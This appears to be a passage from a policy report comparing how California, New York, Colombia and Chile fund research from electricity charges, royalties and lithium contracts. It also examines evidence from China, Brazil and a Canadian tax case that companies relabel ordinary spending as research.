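New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, created the system benefits charge during the restructuring of the late 1990s, so the charge did not depend on the legislature renewing it. The commission avoided the problem of several managers by choosing the New York State Energy Research and Development Authority (NYSERDA), a public corporation founded in 1975, to run the programmes, starting with about $7m in 1998.

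NYSERDA selects research projects mainly through competitions. It publishes a topic and a budget, and reviewers score the proposals. Companies, universities and other organisations can apply, whereas Britain's Low Carbon Networks Fund accepted proposals only from utilities. In 2016 the Public Service Commission made the charge part of a ten-year Clean Energy Fund, which also paid for much larger programmes to get existing technology into homes and businesses.

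Evergreen Economics' 2017 evaluation discusses two NYSERDA programmes among other programmes, one for exploratory research and one for developing technology and markets. A single manager can give the public one place to look for results. But the evaluation compared how programmes were run, not what their research achieved, so it does not show that New York got better value. California's later experience also showed that a single agency can keep poor records.

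### Agency and utilities side by side

Following the 2017 criticisms, the CPUC found in February 2020 that the utilities' projects were not well enough aligned with state policy, that the utilities consulted outsiders poorly, and that their method of measuring benefits met the rules but was not ideal. When it renewed EPIC for ten years that September, it approved a budget for the Energy Commission but not for the utilities.

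In November 2021 the CPUC let the utilities back in on stricter terms, because it thought they were best placed to bring new technology into use on the grid. It authorised their budgets from the beginning of 2021, so they did not lose a year's money. It also required a review of their performance before they could receive money for 2026–2030.

Its staff used 11 criteria for that review and found significant progress on nine, partial progress on one and none yet on the last, which concerned what the utilities would share with outsiders before public workshops. Nearly all the criteria covered planning and consultation. For measuring benefits, the staff looked at whether the utilities had taken part in workshops on EPIC's goals, so a utility could pass without showing that any project had helped its customers.

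Evergreen Economics' *Second Independent Electric Program Investment Charge (EPIC) Evaluation* (2025) compares the managers more directly. The evaluators checked the central project database, examined about 40 projects in detail and interviewed the managers, the regulator's specialists and US Department of Energy officials.

The Energy Commission attracted matching funds for 85% of its projects, while the utilities rarely attracted any. Matching funds suggest that a company believes in the project, but also that it might have done some of the research without EPIC.

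The utilities kept better public records than the Energy Commission, which put most of its information into its own database instead of the central one the regulator required. Some important details were missing from both databases. The evaluators could calculate that the utilities' completed projects took 3.5 years on average, but they could not do the same for the agency's projects or check its annual reports against the central database. The central database also overwrote old progress updates with new ones for all projects.

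Because the records of what projects had done were incomplete, the evaluators could not verify EPIC's overall effect and had to rely on what its managers, especially the Energy Commission, told them. By then customers had paid over $2bn for EPIC projects. EPIC had also paid a consultancy almost $3m to develop ways of measuring its benefits, according to Energize Innovation's *Measuring Innovation Progress to Guide Future Investment*. That work finished in 2020, but the methods were of limited use without complete records.

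Comparing how well the Energy Commission and the utilities chose projects is harder, because they had different jobs. The Commission awards grants for everything from applied research to helping new products reach the market, while the utilities test technology on their own networks. A utility's trial should lead to a practical result sooner, even if the Commission's research is worth more in the long run.

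State law also steers them toward different kinds of projects. It requires the Energy Commission to fund projects that lead to "technological advancement and breakthroughs". Under the guidelines for research that utilities propose, spending on projects with a low probability of success should be minimized. The CPUC did not formally apply these guidelines to EPIC, but it still refers to them. A utility that followed them would avoid the risky projects for which public support is easiest to justify.

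Neither side has a clear advantage on overheads. San Diego Gas & Electric has one full-time employee running its $3.2m-a-year EPIC programme. Even a small programme has to produce an investment plan, annual reports and database entries and hold public workshops, so compliance takes up a larger share of a small budget. Coordinating the four managers costs comparatively little. The CPUC has allowed up to $3.5m more for the coordination contract in the current cycle, or about 0.4% of EPIC's budget if spread over five years. The two databases are the most obvious duplication. The evaluators also found that the managers met regularly but kept little record of the results.

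The Energy Commission has had an easier time than the utilities with the rules on inventions. Utilities' EPIC contracts must give California "march-in rights", which let the state step in if the owner of an invention does not patent it in a way that benefits customers. Southern California Edison complained that national laboratories could not sign such contracts because federal law reserves similar rights for the US Department of Energy. The Energy Commission waives its rights when it works with recipients tied to that department.

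Edison's difficulty does not seem to have been widespread. San Diego Gas & Electric had no such problem, and Pacific Gas and Electric said the rules had done its projects no serious harm. The CPUC refused Edison a general waiver because the company had given too few details of its proposed projects. It did agree to drop the conditions for utility projects whose results are free for anyone to use.

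The evidence from EPIC does not support the Legislative Analyst's expectation that utilities would choose better research than a public agency, but it also does not show that the agency chose better projects.

### Pressure from electricity bills

In October 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to look for savings that would make energy bills more affordable. The CPUC's staff then proposed that EPIC's managers report how they were cutting administrative costs, including staff costs. All four managers objected. The CPUC replied that it had not meant to encourage staff cuts and only wanted to know how any savings affected the programme.

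CPUC's *Decision Adopting Electric Program Investment Charge Strategic Objectives* (March 2026) kept the total at its 2021–2025 level of $185m a year until 2030 and kept the utilities as managers. Each manager can ask for an increase in line with inflation, and without one the budget will buy less research each year.

The gas programme receives a fixed sum, so inflation has reduced the value of its funding. It received $24m a year in 2025, according to Ng (2025), in *Highlights from 10 Years of Research and Development*, a presentation for the Energy Commission. The figure was the same in 2011, and US consumer prices have risen by more than 40% since then.

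The CPUC did change what happens to unspent money. Managers used to return interest to customers at the end of each investment cycle and keep uncommitted money for the next one. They must now return interest every year and uncommitted money at the end of each cycle. This probably saves customers little, because the old rules already reduced the next cycle's charge by the amount left over. A manager with $10m unspent used to collect $10m less in the next cycle, whereas now it refunds the $10m and collects the full amount. But customers get their money back sooner, and a manager can't quietly build up a balance, as Brazil's power companies did.

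Customers still pay months before the regulator approves the projects. The current cycle began in January 2026, but the managers had until 26 August to submit their investment plans. The charge raises $185m a year, or about $120m by that date. The CPUC extended the deadline partly because it had just adopted 13 objectives that the plans must address, such as cheaper charging for trucks and faster connections to the grid. The objectives are meant to supply the priorities that the evaluators found missing in 2017.

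The CPUC has ordered another evaluation for 2028, before it decides whether EPIC should continue after 2030. San Diego Gas & Electric questioned whether this would be worth the cost, given the pressure on bills and the difficulty of changing projects halfway through a cycle. The CPUC went ahead because the last evaluators lacked the data to answer all their questions. It expects the program's managers to have completed their database entries by 2028. If the Energy Commission, which manages four-fifths of the money, has not completed its entries, the evaluators will again have to rely on its own account of what that money achieved.

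## Did royalties reserved for science in Colombia and Chile reach research?

Colombia and Chile have tried to pay for research from the state's income from oil and minerals, mostly without asking companies for anything extra, whereas California and New York pay for energy research through customers' bills. Colombia's constitution reserves a share of royalties for science, but regional governors controlled most of the projects, and the government later moved some of the unspent money to transport infrastructure. Chile's politicians linked a mining tax to innovation without making the link legally binding. Chile's lithium contracts, however, require two companies to pay for research every year.

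### Colombia's 10%

Colombia used to give most royalties to the places where companies extracted oil and coal. A constitutional amendment, the Congreso de la República's *Acto Legislativo 5 de 2011* (2011), spread the money across the country through several funds. One of them, the Fund for Science, Technology and Innovation, receives 10% of royalties. Its legal purpose is to increase the regions' scientific capacity and competitiveness, which covers more than research.

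The fund had a regional purpose with good reason, because Colombia's spending on science and technology was concentrated in two cities. Until 2012, Bogotá accounted for 52% of it and Medellín for 26%, according to Sur's opinion article *Ciencia o vías falso dilema*. An ordinary national competition would probably have kept most of the money there. The fund instead gave each of the country's 32 departments, and Bogotá, a share based on population, poverty and unemployment. A poor department with few researchers could therefore receive more than a richer one with good laboratories.

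Until the rules changed, a project went through five steps:

1. Anyone could draft a proposal, including universities and companies.
2. The governor decided whether to submit it to the fund.
3. Colciencias, the national science agency, checked the paperwork and convened a panel of experts.
4. An approval board of national officials, six governors and university representatives voted on it and named a public body to run it.
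5. That body hired contractors and started work.

Governors were a minority on the board, but a project needed a governor's support to reach it, and the board usually gave the project back to a governor to run. The Universidad Nacional de Colombia bulletin *Regalías para fortalecer ciencia, tecnología e innovación como motor de desarrollo regional* (2017) concludes that Colombia in practice had 33 science funds instead of one. It cites a report by the comptroller general, who audits public spending. Departmental governments ran 201 of the 271 projects approved by 2015, worth about 1.8tn of the total 2.2tn pesos. Researchers often had to lobby the governor, and their project could be given to someone else after approval.

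The university wanted more control over this money, so its complaints are not neutral. But the comptroller's figures support the main one.

### Why the money was slow

By December 2016 the fund had received about 3.8tn pesos (roughly US$1.3bn at the time), an average of 760bn pesos a year. Between 2012 and 2015 it accumulated 1.5tn pesos that it had not allocated to projects, and some departments spent nothing. Approvals then nearly stopped, with only three new projects in 2016.

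The deputy director of Colciencias told the university that his agency received 11,000 research and innovation proposals between 2012 and 2016, and that 256 of them went to the fund. The national planning department gives the same number for approved projects, so governors may have submitted more than 256, but either way only a small fraction of the proposals got through.

*Informe de auditoría desempeño No. 145 de 2016*, an audit by the comptroller's office (Contraloría General de la República), followed 33 projects worth 380bn pesos. The projects took an average of 445.5 days from submission to the start of work. The table shows the average number of days for the two main stages.

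| Year of approval | Projects | Submission until the fund notified the body running the project | Notification until the first contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17 | 144 | 280 |
| 2013 | 11 | 200 | 283 |
| 2014 | 3 | 189 | 284 |
| 2015 | 2 | 103 | 281 |

Approval became faster after 2013, though the sample includes only two projects from 2015. The second stage, which departmental governments mostly handled, did not improve.

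In the first stage, checking paperwork took 45% of the time and the board's deliberations took 6%. The paperwork check did not cover the quality of the studies, the costs or the budget. By 2014 Colciencias was checking each project six times on average. The auditors suggested that the requirements had become stricter, proposals had got worse or officials were applying the rules inconsistently.

If the body running a project was not ready to start within six months, the board could take the money back or extend the deadline by another six months. But the government of Cauca, in the south-west, had still not started one of its projects after 1,096 days. The board could no longer cancel the project because it had already received its certificate of readiness.

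Only 3 of the 33 projects kept to their timetable. Five had finished, and four of those had taken at least 45% longer than planned. The typical project still under way was 50% complete after 75% of its planned time. The auditors also reported that 71% of the bodies running projects were on schedule, which is hard to reconcile with 3 in 33. They warned that the progress these bodies reported might not match the work done. The auditors chose the sample to cover different kinds of project, so the exact proportions may not apply to the whole fund.

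### What the money paid for

The comptroller's report divided the 2.2tn pesos of projects approved by 2015 roughly as follows.

| Use | Billion pesos | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National science and technology programmes, such as farming, health and energy | 1,100 | 50% |
| Scholarships and training | 500 | 22% |
| Ondas, a science programme for schoolchildren | 355 | 16% |
| Technology centres and parks | 150 | 7% |
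| Public engagement with science | 80 | 4% |

At most about half of the money therefore went to what most people would call research. The rest could still fit the fund's legal purpose, because a region without scientists has to train some first. But some of it fits poorly, such as the 56% of spending in the Ondas projects in Santander and Caquetá that went on internet connections and computer equipment.

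The comptroller, Edgardo Maya, objected that 35bn of the 165bn pesos in scholarships at Colombian universities went to institutions that the education ministry ranked below 30th. This criticism is fair if the aim was to train the best researchers, but less so if it was to build universities outside the big cities. Amanda Granados of the comptroller's office made a more serious criticism, that the scholarships had no connection to research projects. Enrique Forero, president of the national academy of sciences, said that graduates would have nowhere to use their training and that some new laboratories stood empty.

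Some projects were useful. Antioquia's government studied how explosive the coal dust in its mines was, and the auditors saw mines using the results to protect workers. A 50.5bn-peso farming programme around Bogotá reached more than 2,900 people in 79 municipalities. The university also had to train 672 people in administration to manage it.

It is doubtful that the fund increased Colombia's total research. The budget of Colciencias shrank while the fund accumulated unspent money, so the royalties may have partly replaced ordinary science funding. In 2015 the country spent 0.24% of its national income on research and development. Including other scientific activities, it spent 0.63%, against a target of 2% by 2019.

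### The transfer to roads

In 2017 Congress amended the constitution again. *Acto Legislativo N° 04 de 08 de septiembre de 2017* (2017) set aside 7% of royalties for twenty years to help carry out the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas. It also required the government to move 60% of the science fund's unapproved balance at the end of 2016 to transport infrastructure for the peace agreement, according to the text published by Función Pública, the civil service department. Half of that money went through the new peace allocation.

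According to the National University's bulletin, the government took 1.5tn pesos for rural roads. The amendment refers to transport infrastructure in general, and the amount looks too high. The fund had received 3.8tn pesos and approved about 2.2tn, which leaves 1.6tn. A 60% transfer would be about 1tn, and a transfer of 1.5tn would require a balance of 2.5tn. The bulletin may have quoted the whole balance instead of the part that moved, or the balance may have been larger than these figures imply.

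Building roads in areas damaged by the war was a reasonable use for idle money, but the transfer weakened the incentive to spend money on science in future. A governor who preferred roads to research had less reason to hurry, since unspent money could end up paying for roads.

Brazil's government could withhold money from its science fund, including the oil royalties in CT-Petro, through the annual budget. Colombia's government needed a constitutional amendment, which should have been much harder to get, but Congress passed it under a special procedure for laws implementing the peace agreement. The Corte Constitucional upheld the amendment in *C-020/18* (2018), ruling that Congress had not exceeded its power to change the constitution.

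### Open calls since 2018

The same amendment tried to fix the fund by requiring open public competitions, limiting them to members of the national science system, and having the winners run their own projects. This removed the governors' control over project submissions and their usual role in running the projects. The change needed a further law, which Congress passed in 2018. Jaime Restrepo Cuartas, a former head of Colciencias who had helped to create the 10% share, warned that pressure from governors could still make the reform meaningless.

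Projects continued to run late. Auditors at the Contraloría General de la República reported in *Contraloría General detecta 99 alertas en proyectos contratados con recursos de regalías* (2020) that 53 science projects worth 321bn pesos would finish too late to help in the worst phase of the pandemic. Two years later the Procuraduría General de la Nación (2022), which supervises public officials, looked at 55 projects that the fund had approved in 2020 to equip regional laboratories against covid. Only 14 had finished by August 2022, when the health emergency was already over. The office put the unfinished share at 84%, but 41 of 55 is 75%.

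Emergency laboratory projects are a hard test for any new system because suppliers everywhere were short of equipment. But the delay was similar to the one auditors found in 2016, so changing who chose the projects did not fix it.

Record-keeping was also poor. *Más de $69.000 millones sin soporte* (Contraloría General de la República, 2026) covers scholarship projects in Chocó and Magdalena, two of the poorer departments. Auditors could not verify how the projects had used more than 69bn pesos, because they found no lists of beneficiaries, proof of payment or evidence that anyone had studied. The missing records don't prove theft, but without them it is impossible to tell whether the money trained anyone.

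The sums available have grown. Sur's *Regalías billonarias para la ciencia, la tecnología y la innovación* reports that 6.9tn pesos were available for 2025 and 2026, and that the Procuraduría had asked for measures to speed up approvals and projects. Some of that money may be left over from earlier years. The article attributes the accumulation of funds to rigid rules. Researchers had already made the same complaint in 2017, before open calls existed.

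### Chile's mining tax and innovation fund

Chile's government tried to create a similar link in 2004, when the president proposed a royalty on mining sales and an innovation fund in the same bill (Presidencia de la República, *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República*, 2004). He based the royalty on the state's ownership of the country's minerals. According to Leturia and Merino, who had both worked for the mining industry's association, the government announced the royalty to create a special science and technology fund, and Congress rejected the royalty.

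The government succeeded the following year with a different charge, a tax on mining companies' operating income. The Ministerio de Hacienda's *Establece un impuesto específico a la actividad minera* (2005) added it to the existing income tax law, and the largest producers initially paid 5%. The innovation fund had become a separate bill. BCN's *Creación de Fondo de Innovación para la Competitividad*, the Chilean congressional library's record of the Senate debate, shows that the bill did not get its committee report until November 2005, months after the tax had become law. The government financed the fund through the annual budget from 2006.

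The separation mattered because, under Chile's constitution, taxes go to the general treasury and a law may not tie them to a particular use, except for national defence and local development works. If the 2004 royalty had been a price for using state property, its supporters could have argued that this ban did not apply, but a charge in the income tax law is plainly a tax. The promise to spend mining money on innovation was therefore political, and the government and Congress could decide each year how much to provide.

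Chile's mining tax was not strictly earmarked for its innovation fund, so *Balance sobre el Impuesto Específico a la Actividad Minera*, a review by the state copper commission, Cochilco, calls the fund "associated" with the tax. In the years reviewed, annual revenue from the tax ranged from US$250m to US$629m, mainly because copper prices changed. Under a strict earmark, research funding would have risen and fallen with that revenue. By setting the funding through the budget, the government could keep it steadier, but could also cut it when copper was expensive.

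Chile also gave regional governments part of the fund, about a quarter from 2008. A 2023 law replaced the mining tax with a "mining royalty", which took effect in 2024. It charges the largest copper producers 1% of their sales, plus a percentage that rises with their operating margin. The law defines the royalty as a tax, so the constitutional ban still applies.

The law also replaced the regions' share of the innovation fund with a new regional fund for productivity and development. Its purposes include research, business promotion and regional development, so a regional government can comply while spending little on science. Chile distributes the money under the same rules as its general regional development fund. Like Colombia's rules, these have the weakness of not allocating money according to where the researchers are.

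### The lithium contracts

The payments closest to a research obligation come from lithium. Corfo, Chile's state development agency, owns mining rights in the Salar de Atacama, a salt flat that holds some of the world's largest lithium reserves. An American company, Albemarle, and a Chilean one, SQM, extract lithium there under contracts with Corfo.

An amendment of November 2016 required Albemarle to make annual research payments and let Corfo's council choose the recipients and amounts (Diario Oficial, 2024). SQM's contract from January 2018 has a similar clause (Corfo, *Resolución 1005*). The payments are contractual levies, not taxes, so the constitutional ban on earmarking doesn't apply.

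SQM pays a fixed US$11m to US$19m or so a year for research, so this funding does not fall with the lithium price. The two companies' total payments to Corfo fell from almost US$4bn in 2022 to US$339m in 2025, according to La Tercera's *Salar de Atacama* (2026). If Corfo had reserved 5% of that total for research, the research budget would have dropped from about US$200m to US$17m.

The rest of the government's lithium income has no such protection. The 2025 budget assumed a lithium price of US$15,000 a tonne, but the actual price was around US$10,000. Cooperativa's *Estrategia del Litio marca nuevo hito bajo la sombra de polémica venta* (2026) reports that Corfo sold assets to cover a US$387m gap in the national budget. The research money goes directly from the company to the recipient Corfo selects, so the treasury has less opportunity to use it.

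### The dispute over the clean technology institute

Corfo planned to spend much of SQM's research money on a single new institute for clean technology in the northern region of Antofagasta. On 4 January 2021 its council chose a consortium led by Associated Universities Inc., an American non-profit best known for running radio observatories. Corfo (2021) defended the choice by saying the consortium included Chilean universities and companies. The losing bidders were Fundación Chile and Corporación Alta Ley, Chilean organisations with experience in mining technology.

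Opponents asked the comptroller general to rule on whether the process had been legal and impartial. Twenty-seven of the 43 senators asked the president to void the tender and order an investigation (Provoste, Allende and colleagues, 2021).

Two questionnaires by CIPER, an investigative news outlet, set out the main criticisms. In its *Cuestionario* to Felipe Commentz, CIPER asked why the winner had received the top mark for its participants when it had no committed mining companies and no research bodies from Antofagasta. He replied that this criterion counted for only 10% of the score and also covered how participants would work with other organisations. If so, the mark had a limited effect on the result, but the lack of mining companies was still a problem for an institute meant to help Chilean mining.

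CIPER's *Cuestionario* to Pablo Terrazas, the head of Corfo, concerned a conflict of interest. Terrazas had withdrawn from the tender because he sat on the boards of both losing bidders, but he attended the October 2020 council meeting that changed SQM's contract, and the minutes record him suggesting the change. CIPER said the change removed US$50m of research money from the tender. Terrazas replied that the two decisions were entirely independent. Even if they were, a small group of officials could change the institute's budget while companies and universities were bidding to run it.

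### What the lithium money has produced

The institute began operating in mid-2025, more than seven years after SQM accepted the research clause. According to Diario Financiero's *ITL completa su primer año con un portafolio de ocho proyectos* (2026), it was due to have received US$30m by the end of July 2026, out of US$242m promised for its first decade. It had 13 employees and had selected its first eight projects, worth almost US$50m, of which the institute will pay US$24.6m and the participants US$25.3m.

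One project accounts for most of the total. Antofagasta Minerals, a large copper company, is leading a trial of an electric monorail to carry ore out of open-pit mines, at a cost of up to US$41.2m. The other seven projects cover subjects such as reusing old batteries, controlling dust and cleaning solar panels with a robot. A big trial can test equipment that a university could not afford, but much of the institute's early record depends on one machine. Antofagasta Minerals would also gain a great deal if the monorail works, so it might have paid for a larger share.

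The institute expected results within one to four years of signing agreements in mid-2026. A second call for proposals, which includes lithium itself, closed in July.

SQM's original contract ends in 2030, but the company has formed a joint venture with Codelco, the state copper company, to continue until 2060. The terms put to public consultation for the later period include a research clause. Albemarle's contract runs until the early 2040s, and a 2024 amendment kept its research obligation (Diario Oficial, 2025). Corfo has units that monitor the contracts (Diario Oficial, 2026).

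### Comparing the two countries

| | Colombia's science fund | Chile's innovation fund | Chile's lithium payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 10% of royalties, in the constitution | Annual budget | Contracts with two companies |
| Who decided | Governors and an approval board, then open calls | Government and Congress set the budget; regions controlled part of it | Corfo's council, then the institute it chose |
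| Speed | 445 days on average from submission to start in the 2016 sample | New money each year | Over seven years from SQM's clause to an operating institute |
| What auditors or reviewers measured | Delays, spending, missing records | Revenue from the associated tax | Too early for results |

Colombia had the strongest legal guarantee but still lost a large part of its unspent money. Its rules protected the amount going into the fund but did little to get the money spent. Chile's lithium payments were better protected, partly because they did not go through the national budget, but they took even longer to support a working institute.

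Colombia's governors and Chile's Corfo could both influence who received the money without having to show that the research was good, although Colombia's system was regional and Chile's was national. Colombia's auditors at least checked whether projects finished on time and, in one case, whether mines used the results. Neither country has published a comparison with the research its companies and universities would have done without the money.

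## How much of the reported research was ordinary business under another name?

In Colombia, public bodies were slow to spend the research money. Companies that spend it themselves may use it for things that are not research, or for research that is useful only to them. Auditors have found examples in the energy schemes but have not estimated how common they are. The best estimate comes from a Chinese tax incentive, where about a quarter of the research spending that companies reported seems to have been ordinary spending.

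### Three behaviours

Relabeling means reporting ordinary business spending as research. A utility might buy new billing software and call it a study of customer data. The company's other accounts can reveal this, because the budget that used to pay for the software falls by about as much as research spending rises. An inspector can also ask what was unknown when the project began, because a project with no unknowns is not research.

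A company may also pay its own affiliates, such as a laboratory owned by the same group. Ownership records make this easy to spot. It is harder to tell whether the price was fair, which requires an outside quote, or whether the laboratory would have received the money without the obligation.

The hardest behaviour to detect is choosing projects that serve only the company that pays for them. The work may be real research by an independent university, so the accounts look normal. An inspector would have to check a few years later whether any other company had used the result. In 2021 one of ANEEL's two indicators for its research programme was the number of completed projects whose results were in use inside or outside the company, so a project that helped one utility counted as much as one that the whole industry adopted.

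Relabeling ordinary business as research is the worst of these practices because it adds no research. Paying affiliates and choosing projects that serve only the payer are self-dealing, but they can still produce useful knowledge. If a distributor's project cuts its own costs, the customers who paid for the work eventually benefit. The stronger objection to such a project is that the company already had a reason to do it.

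### A tax threshold in China

China's InnoCom programme taxes the profits of companies certified as high-tech at a lower rate, which from 2008 was 15% instead of 25%. To qualify, a company had to report research spending of at least a set share of its sales and meet other conditions, such as employing enough graduates. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011.

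This tax incentive is outside the energy industry, and companies could ignore it. But like a research obligation, it sets a percentage of sales and makes falling short costly.

A hypothetical company with sales of 1,000m yuan and a profit of 100m spends 25m on research. Companies of its size had to spend 3% of sales to qualify for a lower tax rate, so it is 5m short. If it spends another 5m on real research, its profit falls to 95m but its tax falls from 25m to 14.25m, leaving its owners 5.75m better off. If it instead reports 5m of office costs as research, its profit stays at 100m, its tax falls to 15m and its owners gain 10m.

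The researchers first counted how many companies reported each level of research spending. Without thresholds, the number should change smoothly from one level to the next, but it spiked at 3%, 4% and 6%, the thresholds for large, medium and small companies. Each size group had a spike only at its own threshold. Large foreign-owned companies, which already paid low tax rates before 2008, showed no spike until the government ended their tax privileges that year. This pattern is hard to explain by anything except the tax cut.

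They then estimated what companies would have reported without it. This is called a bunching method because it measures how many companies bunch just above a threshold. They fitted a smooth curve to the companies far enough from the threshold to have no reason to react, and extended it across the range around the threshold. Suppose the curve predicts 100 companies between 2% and 3% and 60 between 3% and 4%, but the actual numbers are 70 and 90. About 30 companies must have moved up to qualify. If they moved from an average of 2.5% to exactly 3%, the average for all 160 companies rises from about 2.88% to 2.97%, an increase of 3%, which is smaller than the real increases.

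| Yearly sales | Threshold | Rise in reported research near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50m yuan | 6% | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| 50m–200m yuan | 4% | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
| Over 200m yuan | 3% | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

The evidence of relabeling is in the last column. Chinese companies record research as an administrative expense, alongside managers' salaries, business travel and office equipment. These other expenses fell sharply exactly at each threshold. For large companies, the drop equaled about a quarter of the research spending they had to report.

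The drop in other expenses does not directly measure relabeling, because companies that chose to qualify differed from those that didn't. The researchers therefore built a model in which each company chooses how much research to do and how much of its other costs to relabel. They adjusted the model until it reproduced the spikes, the drop and the relationship between research and productivity. In the fitted model, relabeling accounts for 24.2% of reported research.

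That estimate is careful but depends on the model. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, some companies may have cut their office costs to pay for real research, or started counting research previously recorded as overheads. Either would make the true share lower. The researchers also looked for companies shifting other kinds of cost or misreporting sales, and found no sign of either.

The 24% figure should not be applied to energy companies. In China a small amount of relabeling could cut the tax on a company's entire profit, whereas a Brazilian utility that relabels R$1m saves at most R$1m. Brazilian utilities also have to submit each project to ANEEL for scoring. On the other hand, companies in China chose whether to seek the tax cut, and many that could have qualified did not, but a Brazilian utility has to report some research even if it sees no use for it.

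The Chinese test would be difficult to repeat in Brazil, where almost every large power company must meet the same minimum. Researchers could instead check whether distributors' other costs fell when their research rate rose in 2023, but the increase gave them control of at most another 0.1% of revenue, which is probably too little to see in their accounts.

Relabeling also makes research look less productive than it is. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling real research would raise a company's productivity by 9%, and they argue that China's apparently low return on reported research results from relabeling. The same problem affects the Brazilian evaluations. Where they show few useful results for the money, readers cannot tell how much of it went to disappointing research and how much was not spent on research at all.

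### Doubtful projects in Brazil

For its 2021 audit of the electricity programme, TCU looked through the titles of the projects on ANEEL's list. The auditors gave ten examples that they thought solved only a company's internal problems:

- a remote call centre
- automatic updating of customer records
- a single login system
- a platform for developing smartphone apps
- a "green building"
- a waste plant
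- a method of valuing social and cultural projects
- a more efficient cooling tower at the Norte Fluminense power plant
- a pilot factory making bricks, tiles and mortar from the same plant's water-treatment sludge
- fewer transformer failures at Coelba, a distributor

The project codes suggest that the ten came from only six companies. GESEL's researchers had also concluded that companies prioritized their own problems and took a short-term view.

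The auditors called this a point for improvement rather than an illegality, and ANEEL did not comment. A stronger conclusion is difficult because, since 2015, the law has given priority to practical results, including better products, processes and techniques, and a more efficient cooling tower fits that description.

The list mixes different kinds of project. The call centre and the login system sound like things a company would simply buy, so they may be relabelled purchases. The cooling tower could be real research with a single user, and the transformer project seems a poor example, because every distributor has transformers that fail. But the auditors judged all ten by their titles, which can be a poor guide to whether the work was research. They did not say how many of the roughly 6,000 projects had similar titles. The list is good evidence that ANEEL's rules let such projects in, but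 it does not show how much money went to them.

Better evidence that the checks were weak is that in 14 of the 60 files sampled (23%), the auditors found no proof that disallowed money had returned to the company's research account. This figure is not comparable with the Chinese 24%. It is a share of files instead of money, and ANEEL can disallow a cost because it is too high or the project is poor, as well as because the work was not research.

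The missing proof matters because the main penalty for relabeling is having to spend the money again. If ANEEL rejects R$1m of ordinary software that a utility reported as research, the R$1m should go back onto the company's unspent balance. Otherwise, the company has met its obligation with software it needed anyway. ANEEL publishes its decision and writes to the company, but mostly relies on the company to correct its own balance. ANEEL told the auditors that it was revising the sector's accounting manual to improve these controls, but they kept the finding because they had seen no evidence that the problem was solved.

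### Paying one's own laboratory

Cepel, the electricity laboratory, is an affiliate that is useful to the whole industry but still weakens the research obligation. Eletrobras founded it while under state control, and Cepel's statutes require the group's subsidiaries to contribute to it. Their contributions provide 81–85% of its income and cover staff, buildings, equipment and other running costs as well as particular projects. Since 2015 the subsidiaries have been able to count these contributions towards the obligation.

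Paying Cepel is convenient for the Eletrobras companies because ANEEL does not inspect the money and so cannot disallow any of it. In 2017 TCU found that these companies had little capacity to carry out their required projects and submitted few final reports, which gave them a strong reason to use this option. The court's auditors also asked whether the option was fair to other power companies.

The later audit concluded that it was. The energy ministry argued that the companies still owed the same percentage, and Cepel argued that everything a research centre spends is spending on research. The strongest point in Cepel's favour is that the national grid operator, the state planning company and the electricity trading chamber all use computer models it developed. A utility working alone would have little reason to write software that others depend on.

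The auditors' evidence that the change did not reduce research is less convincing. They pointed out that the companies' contributions to Cepel, which were R$41m in 2015 and R$32m in 2016, rose to R$94m in 2017 and R$102m in 2020. But the companies had to pay Cepel before the law changed, so if they counted the whole R$102m towards the obligation, about two-fifths of it would match what they were already paying in 2015. The auditors also gave no figures for how much the companies had cut from their own projects.

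The companies tell ANEEL how much they paid Cepel, but ANEEL does not verify the amounts or check whether the contributions and the companies' own projects together reach the legal minimum. The auditors did not assess the quality of Cepel's research.

The same argument applies to oil. Under Brazil's early concessions, Petrobras may spend up to half of its research obligation in its own laboratories. Its engineers know which problems are holding up production, and they can use a result as soon as it works. This avoids the trouble power companies had in using university research. In-house research can also help the rest of the industry if suppliers learn to build the resulting equipment.

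However, in-house spending is the part of the obligation most likely to fund work that Petrobras would have done anyway, and the company can keep valuable results to itself. ANP's ban on using the money for profit prevents a company from overcharging itself but addresses neither problem.

### When is drilling a well research?

A Canadian tax case shows how hard it can be to separate research from ordinary business, even when everyone agrees on what happened. It concerned Hibernia, the Newfoundland oil field whose owners had fought the province's research rule in a separate dispute.

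ExxonMobil's research company was developing a new way to predict how the underground sections of an oil field connect. In early 2005 a well at Hibernia found oil at a depth where older methods had predicted water. The new method suggested that oil in the undeveloped southern part of the field could extend down to 4,800 metres, rather than the 4,000 predicted earlier. That August the owners began drilling a well, B16-54, to test this. The drill bit broke off at 4,600 metres. After three attempts to drill around it, they obtained one pressure reading and some rock samples, which supported the new prediction.

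An ExxonMobil subsidiary with 5% of the field claimed its C$2m share of the C$41m spent on the well in 2005 as scientific research. The tax authorities had already accepted the work on the prediction method as research, and the company argued that the well was the experiment that tested the method.

The Tax Court of Canada rejected the claim in *ExxonMobil Canada Ltd. v. Her Majesty the Queen* (2019). Canadian courts ask whether the work dealt with a technological uncertainty that routine engineering could not remove, whether it tested hypotheses scientifically and kept records, and whether it led to an advance. Justice John Owen also looked at why the owners drilled the well. According to a June 2005 presentation to managers, the well would find the bottom of the oil, help them decide on a C$4–5-a-barrel development and meet an exploration licence commitment. When Chevron, another owner,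 questioned the plan, Hibernia's reservoir manager defended it as a strategic investment.

The judge concluded that testing the new method was incidental. He contrasted the well with a pilot plant, which a company builds to remove uncertainty about a new process. Almost any well drilled in the southern area would have shown whether the prediction was right. The tax law's definition of research reinforced his conclusion, because it excludes drilling for oil even when the drilling collects data for a research project.

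The decision seems right given the owners' documents, which they wrote years before the tax authorities reassessed the claim. A regulator that wants to detect relabeling could likewise ask for the documents in which managers approved the spending. But the exclusion for drilling is crude, since a company that drilled a well purely to test a theory would apparently be refused too.

The case also took a lot of work. The hearing lasted ten days, though it also covered another tax question, and the court heard six witnesses and an expert for each side. By 2021, more than 15 ANEEL officials were taking part in evaluations for a programme of about 6,000 projects.

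### Safeguards

Governments have tried four main safeguards against relabeling and self-dealing, and there is little direct evidence that any of them works.

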